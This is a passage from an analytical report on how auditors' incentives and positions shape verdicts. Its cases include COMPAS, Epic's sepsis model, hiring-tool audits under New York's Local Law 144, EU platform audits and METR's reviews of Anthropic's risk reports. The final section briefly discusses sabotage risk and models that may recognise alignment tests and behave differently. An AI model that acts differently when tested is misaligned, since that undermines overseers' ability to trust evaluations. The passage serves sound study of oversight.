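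The Wisconsin Supreme Court judged COMPAS by another standard in *State v. Loomis* (2016). A defendant argued that sentencing him with the help of a secret formula violated his right to due process. According to *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?* (2025), the court allowed judges to consider the scores as long as they also received warnings that the formula was secret, that no study had validated the tool for Wisconsin, and that some studies had raised questions about how it classifies minority offenders. The court therefore treated possible racial disparity as something a judge should know about, while the reporters had treated it as grounds for failing the tool.

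### A dispute over measured accuracy

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, whose software many US hospitals use for electronic health records, built a model that warns staff when a patient may be developing it. According to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters. The company reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. AUROC is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen patient with sepsis above a randomly chosen patient without it, so random guessing would score 0.5.

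In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 hospitalisations at their own medical centre. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports an AUROC of 0.63. At the alert setting they examined, the model detected a third of sepsis cases, and 12% of its alerts were correct. In 1,000 typical hospitalisations, it would detect about 22 of 66 cases and raise about 159 false alarms.

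The Michigan researchers worked for a hospital that ran the model, so their review was first-party as this report uses the term. Hospital staff have reason to be stricter than a vendor because they earn nothing from selling the model and have to respond to its false alarms and treat the patients it misses. First-party reviewers can therefore have opposite incentives, depending on whether their employer sells the system or uses it.

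Part of the gap came from how each side defined sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says Epic "isn't wrong" in its analysis, but objects that billing codes identify sepsis too imprecisely. NHLBI, the US government's heart, lung and blood institute, describes Epic's definition as based on treatment and care, while the Michigan team used criteria from two federal health agencies. A definition that depends on treatment can make a model look better than it is, because recognising patients whom doctors have already started to treat may count as a success.

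A later study shows how much these choices matter. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the second version of Epic's model on 198,494 hospital encounters in Massachusetts without showing the scores to clinicians. The AUROC was 0.94, 0.89 or 0.85, depending on which of three established definitions of sepsis they used. Under the definition that gave 0.89, the AUROC fell to 0.75 when they counted only patients admitted from the emergency department. Most encounters in the full sample were emergency visits that ended without admission, and those patients are easy to rank as low risk. The AUROC also fell to 0.75 under that definition when they counted only predictions made before anyone ordered a blood test that doctors use when they suspect sepsis.

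An honest reviewer could therefore have reported 0.94 or 0.75 for the same model in the same hospitals. That difference is about as large as the gap between Epic's and Michigan's figures, although it comes from a different version of the model. A dispute that appears to be about measurement may come from earlier choices about which patients to include and how to define a case.

Epic objected in 2021 that the Michigan team had not tuned the sepsis model to its own hospital. The second version, released in November 2022, requires each hospital to train the model on its own patients, using a definition of sepsis common in clinical research. The Michigan study may have prompted the change, but the timing alone doesn't prove it. By May 2025, 78 healthcare organisations were using the new version and 125 were still using the old one.

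The new version does seem better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* found an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 at four US health systems. It also found that staff would receive a large number of alerts, most of them still false. In Massachusetts, an alert setting that caught 82% of cases would have required staff to check about nine patients for each one with sepsis. A vendor who advertises the AUROC and a nurse who complains about the alerts could therefore both be telling the truth.

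Epic's figures were not always too high. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined outside tests of several of the company's models.

| Epic model | AUROC reported by Epic | AUROC in outside tests |
|---|---|---|
| Patient deterioration | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Sepsis, first version | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
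| End-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |

Patel and colleagues name the sepsis, readmission and end-of-life models as falling short. The missed-appointments model fell short by more than any of them at the midpoint, but Epic had published no confidence interval to test it against. Models often perform worse on new patients than on the patients used to develop them, even if the developers reported their results honestly. The table therefore gives buyers reason to expect less than the vendor's figure, but it does not show that the vendor slanted that figure.

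The outside evidence on the first sepsis model is also more limited than it appears. Only three studies met the criteria, and two came from Michigan. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports a range of 0.47 to 0.83 for outside tests, so at least one matched Epic's best figure. Hospitals that doubt a model may also be more likely to test it and publish the result.

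### Families and community auditors

Since 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help staff decide which reports of possible child neglect to investigate. The tool uses public records to estimate how likely the authorities are to remove a child from home within two years. The county commissioned others to evaluate the tool, and people who speak for affected families later reviewed it too, whereas patients had no part in the argument over the sepsis model.

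The county commissioned an evaluation from Stanford University researchers, who compared decisions made before and after it adopted the tool. They reported that staff became somewhat better at identifying children who needed help, and that the gap in how often staff opened cases for Black and white children had narrowed. The ACLU and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group later examined how the tool worked. They objected to its use of records from jails and public mental health services, which can raise a family's score because of events the family can no longer change. County officials have stressed that staff, not the tool, decide whether to investigate.

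These reviews differed mainly in scope. The Stanford researchers asked whether decisions had improved, and the advocates asked whether the score treated families fairly. A tool could improve decisions and still penalise people for having relied on public services. The county chose the question for the evaluation it paid for, as a company can when it hires an auditor.

Affected people can also look for problems themselves. *Who Audits the Auditors?* describes how Twitter users noticed bias in the site's photo cropping. In 2021 the company released the code and offered prizes to people who could demonstrate harm. Users had found the problem first, but Twitter controlled the code and ran the competition.

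Jackson, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Bias Detection*, tested whether ordinary people could do this more systematically. They recruited people through a website for paid research participants and asked each to assess up to three of 13 descriptions of government AI systems, such as one that decides who gets public housing. The paper reports 110 participants, though its methods section counts 130 responses. Participants rated how risky a mistake would be and named the groups it might harm. Of the participants, 81.5% named at least one group on the researchers' own list for that system, but on average they named only about half of the groups on it.

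If a participant named a group that was not on the list, the researchers counted it as a false positive, so the scoring could not show whether participants noticed something the researchers had missed. The study therefore tested how well participants agreed with experts more than it tested what they could add, although finding what experts overlook is one of the main reasons for involving affected people.

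Participants' gender, age, income, education and minority status did not significantly predict their risk ratings. This is only weak evidence that reviewers don't side with people like themselves, because few participants belonged to some of the groups and, as Jackson and colleagues acknowledge, participants were standing in for the people affected by the decisions. Jackson and colleagues also say that their worked example, a social worker concerned about housing and jobs, may have steered participants towards thinking about social inequality. The short test on AI bias that participants had to pass may have had a similar effect.

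In Jackson and colleagues' first statistical model, differences between the systems explained 11% of the variation in ratings, and differences between participants explained another 33%. These figures seem to conflict with their conclusion that ratings depended mostly on the system under review. Some participants may simply have used the upper end of the scale more often. Still, even among reviewers with no client and no stake, the choice of reviewer affected the rating more than the choice of system.

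### Which institutions audit and what follows

*AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) compared audits across institutions. It collected 341 academic studies published from 2018 to 2022 and examined examples of audits by journalists, advocacy groups, law firms, consultants, companies and government bodies. The table summarises the differences most relevant to a reviewer's position.

| Reviewer | How the reviewer comes to a system | Usual evidence | What tends to follow |
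|---|---|---|---|
| Regulators | A request from the organisation, or the regulator's own concern | Documents, tests and staff interviews | Fines and standards |
| Law firms working for companies | A client hires them | Internal documents, models and data | Mostly unknown, because the work is confidential |
| Law firms working for affected people | Complaints about harm | Testimony, documents and legal research | Withdrawn systems and forced disclosure |
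| Consultants | A client hires them | Documents and meetings | Usually unclear |
| Journalists | Often tips from the public | Data collected from websites or donated by users, and interviews | New regulation, lawsuits and changes to systems |
| Academics | Research interests, sometimes with the company that built the system | Statistical tests, often on public data | Often unclear, with occasional reforms |
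| Advocacy groups | The concerns of the people they represent | Public records, interviews and forensic tests | Court victories, bans and publicity |

Law firms make a useful comparison because their staff have similar training. Luminos.Law works for large companies and markets much of its work as "privileged and confidential". Foxglove, a nonprofit, often works with people such as content moderators and warehouse workers. It helped end Britain's use of one algorithm for grading school exams and another for sorting visa applications. Lawyers choose where to work, so their convictions may explain some of this difference. But a client's right to confidentiality would keep a critical finding private whatever the lawyer believed.

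Birhane and colleagues found that journalists' audits had the greatest impact. They based this mainly on ProPublica and The Markup, two of the most prominent outlets in the field, so the comparison mostly leaves out less successful journalists. They also measured what happened after an audit, not whether it was correct, so a mistaken story that led to a new law would count as having more impact than a sound academic paper that nobody read.

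Some argue that the type of auditor matters less to an audit's impact than its goal, target, scope and communication. But those features are hard to separate from the auditor. A consultant whose client sets the scope can't decide to investigate something else, and a journalist without legal powers may never see the internal records.

### How advocates choose their targets

Advocates and journalists tend to examine systems they already suspect. Suppose that 20 of 100 systems have a serious fault, and that tips from the public lead reporters to ten systems, six of which are faulty. If the reporters make no mistakes, they will fail 60% of the systems they examine, which is three times the failure rate for all 100. If the vendors of the other 90 systems commission equally accurate audits and publish only the favourable ones, their published failure rate will be zero. Both rates would misrepresent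 the 100 systems as a whole, even though every report was correct.

A reviewer who chooses a system out of suspicion can still reach a correct verdict on it. The false alarm rates that ProPublica found for COMPAS in Broward County would have been the same whatever its reasons for choosing that risk score. ProPublica says it chose COMPAS because it was one of the most popular risk scores in the country, and chose the county because it was large, used the scores before trial and was in a state with strong open-records laws. These reasons are fairly neutral, although concern about bias in risk scores had prompted the investigation. ProPublica's article also cites a 2013 review of 19 risk assessment methods, which found that most had been through only one or two US validation studies, often by the methods' own developers.

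Advocates can also search a single system for bad results. A reviewer who compares 20 independent pairs of groups, with the usual 5% cut-off for statistical significance, has a 64% chance of finding at least one disparity even if the system treats everyone alike. Publishing only that disparity would be much like buying several opinions and publishing the best. The COMPAS reporters mostly avoided this problem by publishing their data and some results that did not support their case. For example, they reported no significant racial difference in how well the violence score separated high-risk from low-risk defendants.

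Regulators' choices of whom to audit create a similar problem. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, audits organisations that ask for it and those it believes need it, and neither group is likely to be typical. To estimate how many systems fail a requirement, a regulator would have to choose at least some of them at random, as the engineering colleges in Gujarat did when choosing which pollution readings to check. None of the institutions that Birhane and colleagues describe appears to choose its targets that way.

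## Audits paid for by the audited company

A company that pays for an audit can often choose the auditor and what is audited, help set the questions, and decide who sees the results, but the findings may still be unfavorable. *Code & conduct* (Groves, 2024) cites a 2020 audit that Meta commissioned of its own platform, which found failures to protect civil rights on issues from voter suppression to hate speech.

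Hiring software allows a comparison between voluntary and compulsory audits, because two vendors bought audits before New York City began requiring employers to get them.

### HireVue's account of its audit

HireVue sells software that scores job candidates on recorded video interviews and computer games. In April and May 2020, O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), a consultancy led by the writer Cathy O'Neil, audited one use of this software, ready-made assessments for people at the start of their careers (*Description of Algorithmic Audit*, 2020). The software rated candidates on eight qualities, such as adaptability and dependability, and then ranked them. The top candidates went on to an in-person interview, the bottom ones were rejected, and human reviewers looked at the rest.

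ORCAA mainly asked people how HireVue's tool could fail. It interviewed HireVue's data scientists and lawyers, a client, a fairness researcher, and organisations that represent minority and neuro-atypical candidates. It then ranked the concerns together with HireVue, read the company's documents and discussed its procedures with its staff. ORCAA concluded that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". It also listed concerns, such as candidates who opt out and possible score gaps between groups.

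The audit led to at least one change. HireVue's software set aside about 5% of videos for human scoring because they contained too little for the algorithm to score. An analysis prompted by the audit found that this rate differed by ethnicity, largely because minority candidates more often gave very short answers such as "I don't know." HireVue started scoring those answers by algorithm, which closed the gap in how often candidates were sent to a human reviewer. But ORCAA gives no figures on whether those candidates did better or worse once the algorithm scored them.

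HireVue had set its own rule for releasing assessments before the audit. It would refuse to release one only if a difference between groups was both large enough to matter and statistically significant. Suppose 24 of 30 men and 18 of 30 women pass. The women's impact ratio is 0.75, below the four-fifths line, but under HireVue's rules a low ratio from so small a sample is inconclusive, and the difference is not statistically significant (p is about 0.09). HireVue could release the assessment, though it would recommend that clients not use it to disqualify anyone. That may be a sensible way to handle small samples, but a stricter reviewer could have asked for more data before release. ORCAA described the rule and raised no objection.

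ORCAA also checked whether the software predicted the scores that trained human reviewers would have given, or that candidates would have achieved in psychometric tests, and found that it did. If the reviewers were biased, software that imitated them well could be biased too. The check also doesn't show whether high scorers go on to do the job well.

The dispute began when HireVue (2021) announced the results in a press release that quoted the "work as advertised" finding. The release called the audited assessment "a representative use case", although ORCAA had written that the use case was "not necessarily common or representative of HireVue's business overall". It omitted ORCAA's concerns and its warning that it had relied on HireVue's account of which fixes were complete. The release did mention that the audit covered an assessment for early-career candidates.

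In The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021), the co-founder of another monitoring company complains that HireVue turned a thoughtful analysis into marketing and damaged the whole field. HireVue replied that it had been open about the scope and had made the report public. VentureBeat's *What algorithm auditing startups need to succeed* reports that readers first had to sign a legal agreement. Anyone who signed could check the press release against the report, but most readers of a press release won't sign a contract to do so.

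ORCAA shared responsibility for the audit's narrow scope. HireVue's chief data scientist told The Markup that ORCAA had asked to focus on a single use case and that the two chose it together. ORCAA says it encouraged HireVue to pick a "challenging" one. The chief data scientist also said that HireVue did not limit the auditors' access, and that ORCAA did not examine the training data or the code because its method concentrated on the people affected. An auditor with a different method might have found different faults even with the same client and fee, though nothing suggests that HireVue picked ORCAA for its method.

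Companies that expect bad news may never hire an auditor. O'Neil told The Markup that she most often loses work because lawyers fear that an audit will uncover a problem the company can't fix, and that the company will then lose "plausible deniability". If so, companies that buy audits will tend to expect good results or problems they can repair, and their audits will reveal little about the rest of the market. Rumman Chowdhury, who founded an auditing company, said she had turned down work when companies demanded to review her audit before its public release. Those companies could then look for an auditor who would accept the condition.

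### What the pymetrics auditors tested

pymetrics, another screening company, sells games that are supposed to reveal how people think and behave. An employer's best current staff, usually 50 to 100 people, play 12 games, and the company trains a model to recognise job seekers who play like them. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (2021), checked a promise that pymetrics made about these models. Before releasing one, pymetrics said, it tested the model on a balanced sample of past players, typically more than 10,000, who had stated their race and gender. The least successful group had to pass at least 80% as often as the most successful one, both when the top half passed and when only the top 30% did.

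The auditors asked five questions, all about whether the software kept these fairness promises. They read the source code, analysed data and considered how employees might make mistakes or cheat. They concluded that pymetrics had built the software it said it had, with reasonable safeguards against error and deliberate misuse.

Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* describes how the auditors protected their independence. They took the money as a grant, which pymetrics paid before it saw the results. They kept the right to publish, although the code and data stayed confidential. They did not tell pymetrics what the examination would involve, and they looked at seven models, some chosen at random from recent clients.

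| | HireVue audit | pymetrics audit |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor | ORCAA, a consultancy | Researchers at Northeastern University |
| Subject | One set of ready-made assessments | The process for building and testing models before release |
| Main evidence | Interviews and company documents | Source code, data and documents |
| Standard | Concerns raised in interviews, and the four-fifths rule | pymetrics' own fairness promises |
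| Publication | HireVue released the report to readers who signed an agreement | The auditors published a paper |
| Main finding | The assessments "work as advertised" on fairness and bias | The software kept the promises |

These safeguards gave pymetrics few ways to influence the auditors' findings, but did less to stop it from influencing what they tested, because the company had written the promises they were checking. It could keep all of those promises and still recommend people who turned out to be poor employees, since none of them concerned whether the games identify good workers.

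The promises also applied to a sample of past players, who may differ from an employer's real applicants. pymetrics kept searching for a model that passed on this sample, so some models may have passed partly by chance. The company said it continued testing models with real applicants after release, but the auditors did not examine that testing.

Four of the paper's eight authors worked for pymetrics. According to a footnote, they contributed to the paper's background, design and discussion but did not materially write or alter the audit's methods or results. Other researchers had objected to the company calling such a project a third-party audit. Ryan Carrier, who runs the organisation ForHumanity, went further in HR Brew's *What does an audit for bias in automated hiring tech really mean* (2022) and called both the HireVue and pymetrics reports "a consulting gig". He objected that the field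 had no standards to audit against. ForHumanity had launched a certification course for AI auditors, so it stood to gain from a stricter definition of an audit, but the objection is reasonable because, without an outside standard, the Northeastern team could only hold pymetrics to the company's own standard.

Brookings considers the pymetrics audit much more thorough, and finds it relevant that the academics who did it had other income, while the firm that did the weaker audit depended on its fee. Two audits are too few to support the theory that auditors go easy on clients whose business they need, although the contrast fits it and HireVue did announce that it would continue to work with ORCAA. The Northeastern researchers were computer scientists who wanted a publishable paper, which would have led them to examine the code whoever was paying. Both audits also reached the conclusion the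 client had hoped for.

### New York's compulsory bias audit

Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, removed some of the choices that had been open to HireVue and pymetrics, because the city prescribes which groups to compare and the formula for comparing them. Employers still choose the auditor and decide whether the law applies to them.

If the tool selects people, the auditor compares each group's selection rate, as in the earlier example. If it scores them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample.

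Suppose a tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and 52 men and 48 women score above the median. The women's impact ratio is 0.48/0.52, or about 0.92. But if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 14 of them are men, the women's ratio for interviews is 0.06/0.14, or about 0.43. An honest auditor would publish 0.92, because the city's rules require the ratio based on the median. Gerchick and colleagues criticise the use of the median because employers set their own cut-offs, and recommend that auditors report disparities across the whole range of scores.

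The rules also let auditors combine data from several employers that use the same tool. Gerchick and colleagues found audits of HireVue's tools, conducted by DCI Consulting Group and posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington, that seemed to include results from the same calculations. Pooling can help when one employer has too few applicants for a reliable figure. But someone applying to Pfizer can't tell how many of the people in Pfizer's audit applied there, and a fair average could hide one employer's unfair results.

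### Audits that employers did not post

In the autumn of 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers for audits, spending up to 30 minutes on each. Wright and colleagues report the results in *Null Compliance*.

| | Employers searched | Posted an audit | Posted a notice telling applicants about the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
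| Without open jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had posted both documents in a form that complied with the law as the researchers read it. The sample came mostly from employers that had hired Cornell graduates, so it leaned towards professional jobs. The students may also have overlooked some audits, since a follow-up email to employers turned up two more.

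Some of the employers without a posted audit may not have used such tools. Of the 26 that answered the email, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it used such tools elsewhere but, to comply with the law, had stopped using them for jobs in New York City. Another employer posted an audit with a long disclaimer in which it argued that the law does not cover its kind of tool.

Several auditors told Wright and colleagues about clients who had paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to post it. The researchers also know of one employer that took down a report showing impact ratios below 0.8 in two demographic categories. The employer may simply have stopped using the tool, but it did not answer when they asked.

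Withholding a bad audit result can be cheaper for an employer than publishing it. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine at $547,500 a year, or $1,500 a day. If the employer estimates a 5% chance of that fine, the expected cost of not publishing is about $27,000 a year. Publishing a low impact ratio could give a federal agency or a rejected applicant evidence for a discrimination case, which might cost far more. Although publishing the result is enough to comply with the city's law, the employer's lawyers may advise that breaking that law is safer than exposing a possible breach of federal law.

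In the audits that employers did post, nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. About 98% were therefore at or above that threshold, although the paper reports 96%. Auditors told the same group of researchers that many, and perhaps most, tools on the market fall below it. Selective posting would produce such a difference. But the auditors were speaking from memory, and a tool may fall below 0.8 on only one of dozens of ratios. Nobody has re-measured these tools, as engineering colleges re-measured factory pollution in Gujarat, so the posted figures could also be false.

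Nine of the 386 ratios fell below 0.8, while Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio that low in 53% of audits. Much of the gap arises because the first figure counts ratios and the second counts audits. The 386 ratios came from 13 reports, or about 30 per report. If 2.3% of ratios are low and they are scattered at random, about half of all reports will contain at least one. Low ratios probably cluster in certain tools, which would reduce that share, and Gerchick and colleagues had a larger and later collection. Still, a vendor could accurately advertise that 98% of published ratios meet the four-fifths rule, and an advocate could reply, also accurately, that half of the audits contain one that does not.

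### What the auditors reported

For *Auditing Work*, Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 people in the second half of 2023. Many had audited companies with which they already had a relationship. Some offered to prepare clients for an audit, others conducted audits, and others advised on how to fix what an audit found or certified that someone else had done the audit properly. Two who prepared clients said this work paid better than helping with an audit alone. Some employers had conducted the audit in-house, reasoning that another department counted as independent.

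The interviewees disagreed about whether such ties do harm. Two thought payment for an audit could threaten the auditor's independence, and two pointed out that US law forbids financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. Others wanted more flexibility. One said working closely with clients on their record-keeping had made a better audit possible. The evidence on issuer-paid bond ratings also suggested that both sides may be right.

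In many cases the client paid for the audit and wanted it to succeed, but the vendor, which paid nothing, was the obstacle. Vendors often hold the data, although the law places duties on employers. One auditor described having to be "kind of aggressive with the vendor" to get it, and two others said that non-disclosure agreements between clients and vendors had blocked access.

Clients' reactions to bad results could also bias the figures. One auditor said some clients shared little data at first but provided full access once the initial results indicated a problem. Another had heard clients insist that they must have sent the wrong data, which may sometimes have been true. But if a client checks the data only after a bad result, it will correct the errors that made the tool look unfair and leave those that made it look fair. The published ratios will then be too high on average, even if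 every correction is justified and the auditor is honest.

One interviewee said the city gave almost no guidance on sampling, so an auditor acting in bad faith could easily pick records that "would give stellar results" for a client. This interviewee and others said they would never do that. Some auditors guessed applicants' race or sex from their names, although the rules forbid it. One client with no data on sex assumed half its applicants were women because half the population is.

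These accounts have limits. The researchers sent 42 invitations, and some auditors who had published audits under the law declined to take part. Those who accepted had reason to present themselves as more scrupulous than their competitors. But they criticised a law that brought them business, which makes their complaints more believable. In *Code & conduct*, Groves credits the law with giving auditors a standard test and prompting some companies to adopt wider safeguards, but concludes that it "resoundingly failed" to build an auditing system that made hiring fairer.

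The published audits cannot show whether strict auditors lose clients. Gerchick and colleagues identified 11 auditors, three of which produced 56% of the 44 reports. Of the 25 reports from 2023, 13 had a successor in 2024, almost always from the same auditor. Those clients may have stayed because their auditors were lenient or because switching was a nuisance. Any cases of clients leaving a strict auditor would more likely be among the other 12. But some of those employers may have stopped using the tool, and others may have ignored the requirement or received a bad result and kept it private.

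### One problem or 17

The New York State Comptroller's staff found 17 potential violations at 32 companies where the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had found one. Fewer than 17 of the companies may have broken the law, because one company can account for several violations and the Comptroller called them potential.

Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 17 potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and public posting. The 32 companies came from Cornell and ACLU lists of employers with published audits, so they had complied with at least part of the law. The rate of violations among companies that posted nothing could be higher or lower.

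The department told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely mainly on complaints. But when the Comptroller's staff tried to complain through the city's 311 helpline, most of their test calls never reached the department, and in one case the operator told the caller to take the complaint to the employer. A lack of complaints is therefore weak evidence of compliance.

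Wright and colleagues had thought the law gave the department no power to investigate on its own initiative. Timko and Schmidt report that the Comptroller found the department had this power but rarely used it. The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to review audits more carefully and to consult the city's technology office more often. It would not commit to investigating all 17 potential violations, looking for violations beyond those in complaints, or researching why so few people complain.

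Timko and Schmidt write for DCI, which sells these audits and produced a fifth of the reports Gerchick and colleagues collected. Stricter enforcement would probably bring DCI more customers, and some of the 32 companies may already have been its clients. Their article ends by inviting readers to contact DCI about an audit. The article still includes the department's side and the recommendations the department refused, which an article meant only to frighten employers might have left out.

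### Audits of large online platforms in the European Union

Unlike New York's law, the European Union's Digital Services Act requires auditors to judge whether a company has met its duties under the Act. Under Article 37, very large online platforms and search engines must pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor's opinion can be positive, positive with comments, or negative.

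Some of those duties leave much to judgment. Each company must assess the risks its service poses to fundamental rights, democratic processes and public health, among other things. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* points out that the Act prescribes no method for this. A company can therefore choose how to assess its own risks before it pays somebody to judge the result. Pymetrics had a similar freedom when it wrote the promises its auditors tested, although the Act does list the kinds of risk to consider.

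The paper predicts that traditional audit firms will hold a strong position in this work, and warns that their standard procedures may displace the more probing methods that academics have developed. It also raises concerns about subcontracting, tight deadlines and firms that offer many other services. It made these predictions in 2024, based on the legal texts and on firms' marketing and responses to public consultations. Independent researchers could provide a check on the auditors, because the Act lets them apply for access to a platform's data to study the same risks.

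The European Commission can also rule on the duties that the auditors assess. In December 2025 it fined the social network X €120 million for three breaches of the Act. It found that X had deceived users with a blue "verified" checkmark that anyone could buy, kept an inadequate public archive of advertisements, and obstructed researchers' access to public data. A fair test of the paid auditors would compare each of these rulings with the auditor's opinion on the same duty over the same period.

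The timing makes that comparison difficult. The Commission published its preliminary findings against X in July 2024, and large platforms published their first audit reports under the Act that November. An auditor who failed X on those three duties may have followed the Commission, so a negative opinion would not show that paid auditors are strict. An auditor who passed X in a later year might not contradict the Commission if X had since changed the feature.

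The type of duty also matters. Whether an advertisement archive names who paid for each advertisement is a matter of fact, but whether a checkmark deceives people depends on what users think it means. The Commission opened the case, gathered the evidence and gave the verdict, so its judgment is not a neutral standard for such questions. After two years of work, it had some reason to want to find a breach.

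## Company safety reports and outside reviewers at frontier AI labs

The European Commission can investigate a platform without its consent, but outside reviewers of the most advanced AI models usually see only what the developer chooses to show them. Frontier AI labs, the companies that build these models, write reports on whether their models could cause a catastrophe, and some let outsiders check those reports. Since October 2025, the nonprofit METR, which tests advanced models, has reviewed several reports by Anthropic, the developer of Claude. The two organisations judged the same models, often from the same documents, so their disagreements are easier to trace than the disputes over COMPAS or the sepsis model.

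METR takes no payment from Anthropic but works under agreements with it. That makes METR a second-party reviewer in the terminology of AI auditing, although both organisations call this kind of work third-party.

### METR's verdicts on Anthropic's reports

METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion about the overall level of risk in all four reviews, but objected to part of the argument in the three from 2026.

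| METR's review | Anthropic's claim | METR's verdict | Evidence METR received | How the text came out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible | Agreed | Redacted and unredacted drafts, plus answers to follow-up questions | Both organisations revised their documents during the review |
| March 2026 | Sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible | Agreed, but doubted that Anthropic's tests would catch all misbehaviour | An unredacted report and other internal material | METR published reviews of two versions of the report |
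| May 2026 | Catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low | Agreed, but found the report's evidence inadequate | Extra internal material, some of it from an earlier review | METR published an original and an updated review |
| November 2026 | Catastrophic risk from automated research was low, and AI had not yet doubled the speed of Anthropic's research | Agreed that the risk was low, but thought Anthropic had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold | A private version of the report, internal data and staff interviews | Anthropic could redact non-public information |

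Sabotage risk here means the chance that a model, acting on its own, will contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic sent drafts both with and without redactions, so METR could see what would be withheld from the public. METR then asked for more evidence, and both the report and the review went through several revisions as a result (METR, 2025).

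Those revisions probably improved Anthropic's report, but they also make the reviewer's published agreement hard to interpret. If a reviewer objects to a claim and the company drops it before publication, readers see only that the two agree. For each of the next two reports, METR published two reviews, with an appendix explaining how they differed. This lets readers see what METR thought before Anthropic changed anything.

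In March, METR's main disagreement with Anthropic was over how sensitive the company's alignment tests were. These tests check whether the model behaves as intended. METR (2026) pointed out that a model may recognise a test, which would weaken the results. It also noted some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's tests had missed, and suspected that there was more. These objections concerned what the tests could detect, not how honestly Anthropic had reported the results.

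"Very low" also covers a wide range of probabilities. A reviewer who puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in 1,000 and another who puts it at one in 100,000 might both call it "very low". Agreement on such a label is therefore weaker evidence than agreement on a number, and it isn't surprising that METR and Anthropic disagreed mainly about narrower claims.

Companies sometimes report bad news about themselves. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic raised two of the four risk ratings in its report, though neither went above "low". One of the changes followed Anthropic's disclosure of a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a safety filter for chemical and biological topics. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was sceptical of these reports at first but came to value them because Anthropic disclosed alarming things it could have kept quiet.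 Mowshowitz adds that this favourable view assumes Anthropic isn't leaving out the worst.

### The right conclusion from inadequate evidence

Anthropic's February 2026 report argued that Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. Part of the evidence was a survey of how Anthropic's own staff used the model. In May, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion.

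METR thought the survey revealed little about the overall risk because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and the questions were poorly framed. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative when summarising the results.

Suppose a company asks 20 employees whether a model could replace them. Nineteen say no and one doesn't answer, but the company reports 20 noes. The error makes little statistical difference. If the employees were a random sample, 20 noes would be compatible with up to about 14% of all staff thinking the model could replace them, and 19 with up to about 15%. But the error matters if the company wants to say that everybody disagreed, since the employee who didn't answer might have agreed. Anthropic's miscount favoured its own conclusion, as we would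 expect from an allegiance effect, but a careless analyst with nothing at stake could have made the same mistake.

METR wrote that, on the report's evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low. It agreed because more evidence had appeared since the model's release. METR's own tests had indicated that the model could not do research and development in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that it had automated any of those fields. Anthropic had to make its assessment before much of this evidence was available.

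Anthropic therefore passed if the requirement was only to keep the risk from Opus 4.6 very low, but failed if its report also had to show that the risk was very low. The second requirement is stricter but more useful to a regulator, who has to decide on the next model before months of public use have shown whether the company was right.

METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research long before it could do the research alone. Six months later, the two organisations disagreed about whether such a speed-up had already happened.

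### A factor of 2

In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code the company added to its products. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) summarises the company's view that AI had made its research significantly faster than it would be without AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2", in the public report's wording.

METR read a private version that was less certain than the public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate there was just below 2, and that the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used the private figures to calculate the speed-up implied by one leading indicator, and got 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than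 two".

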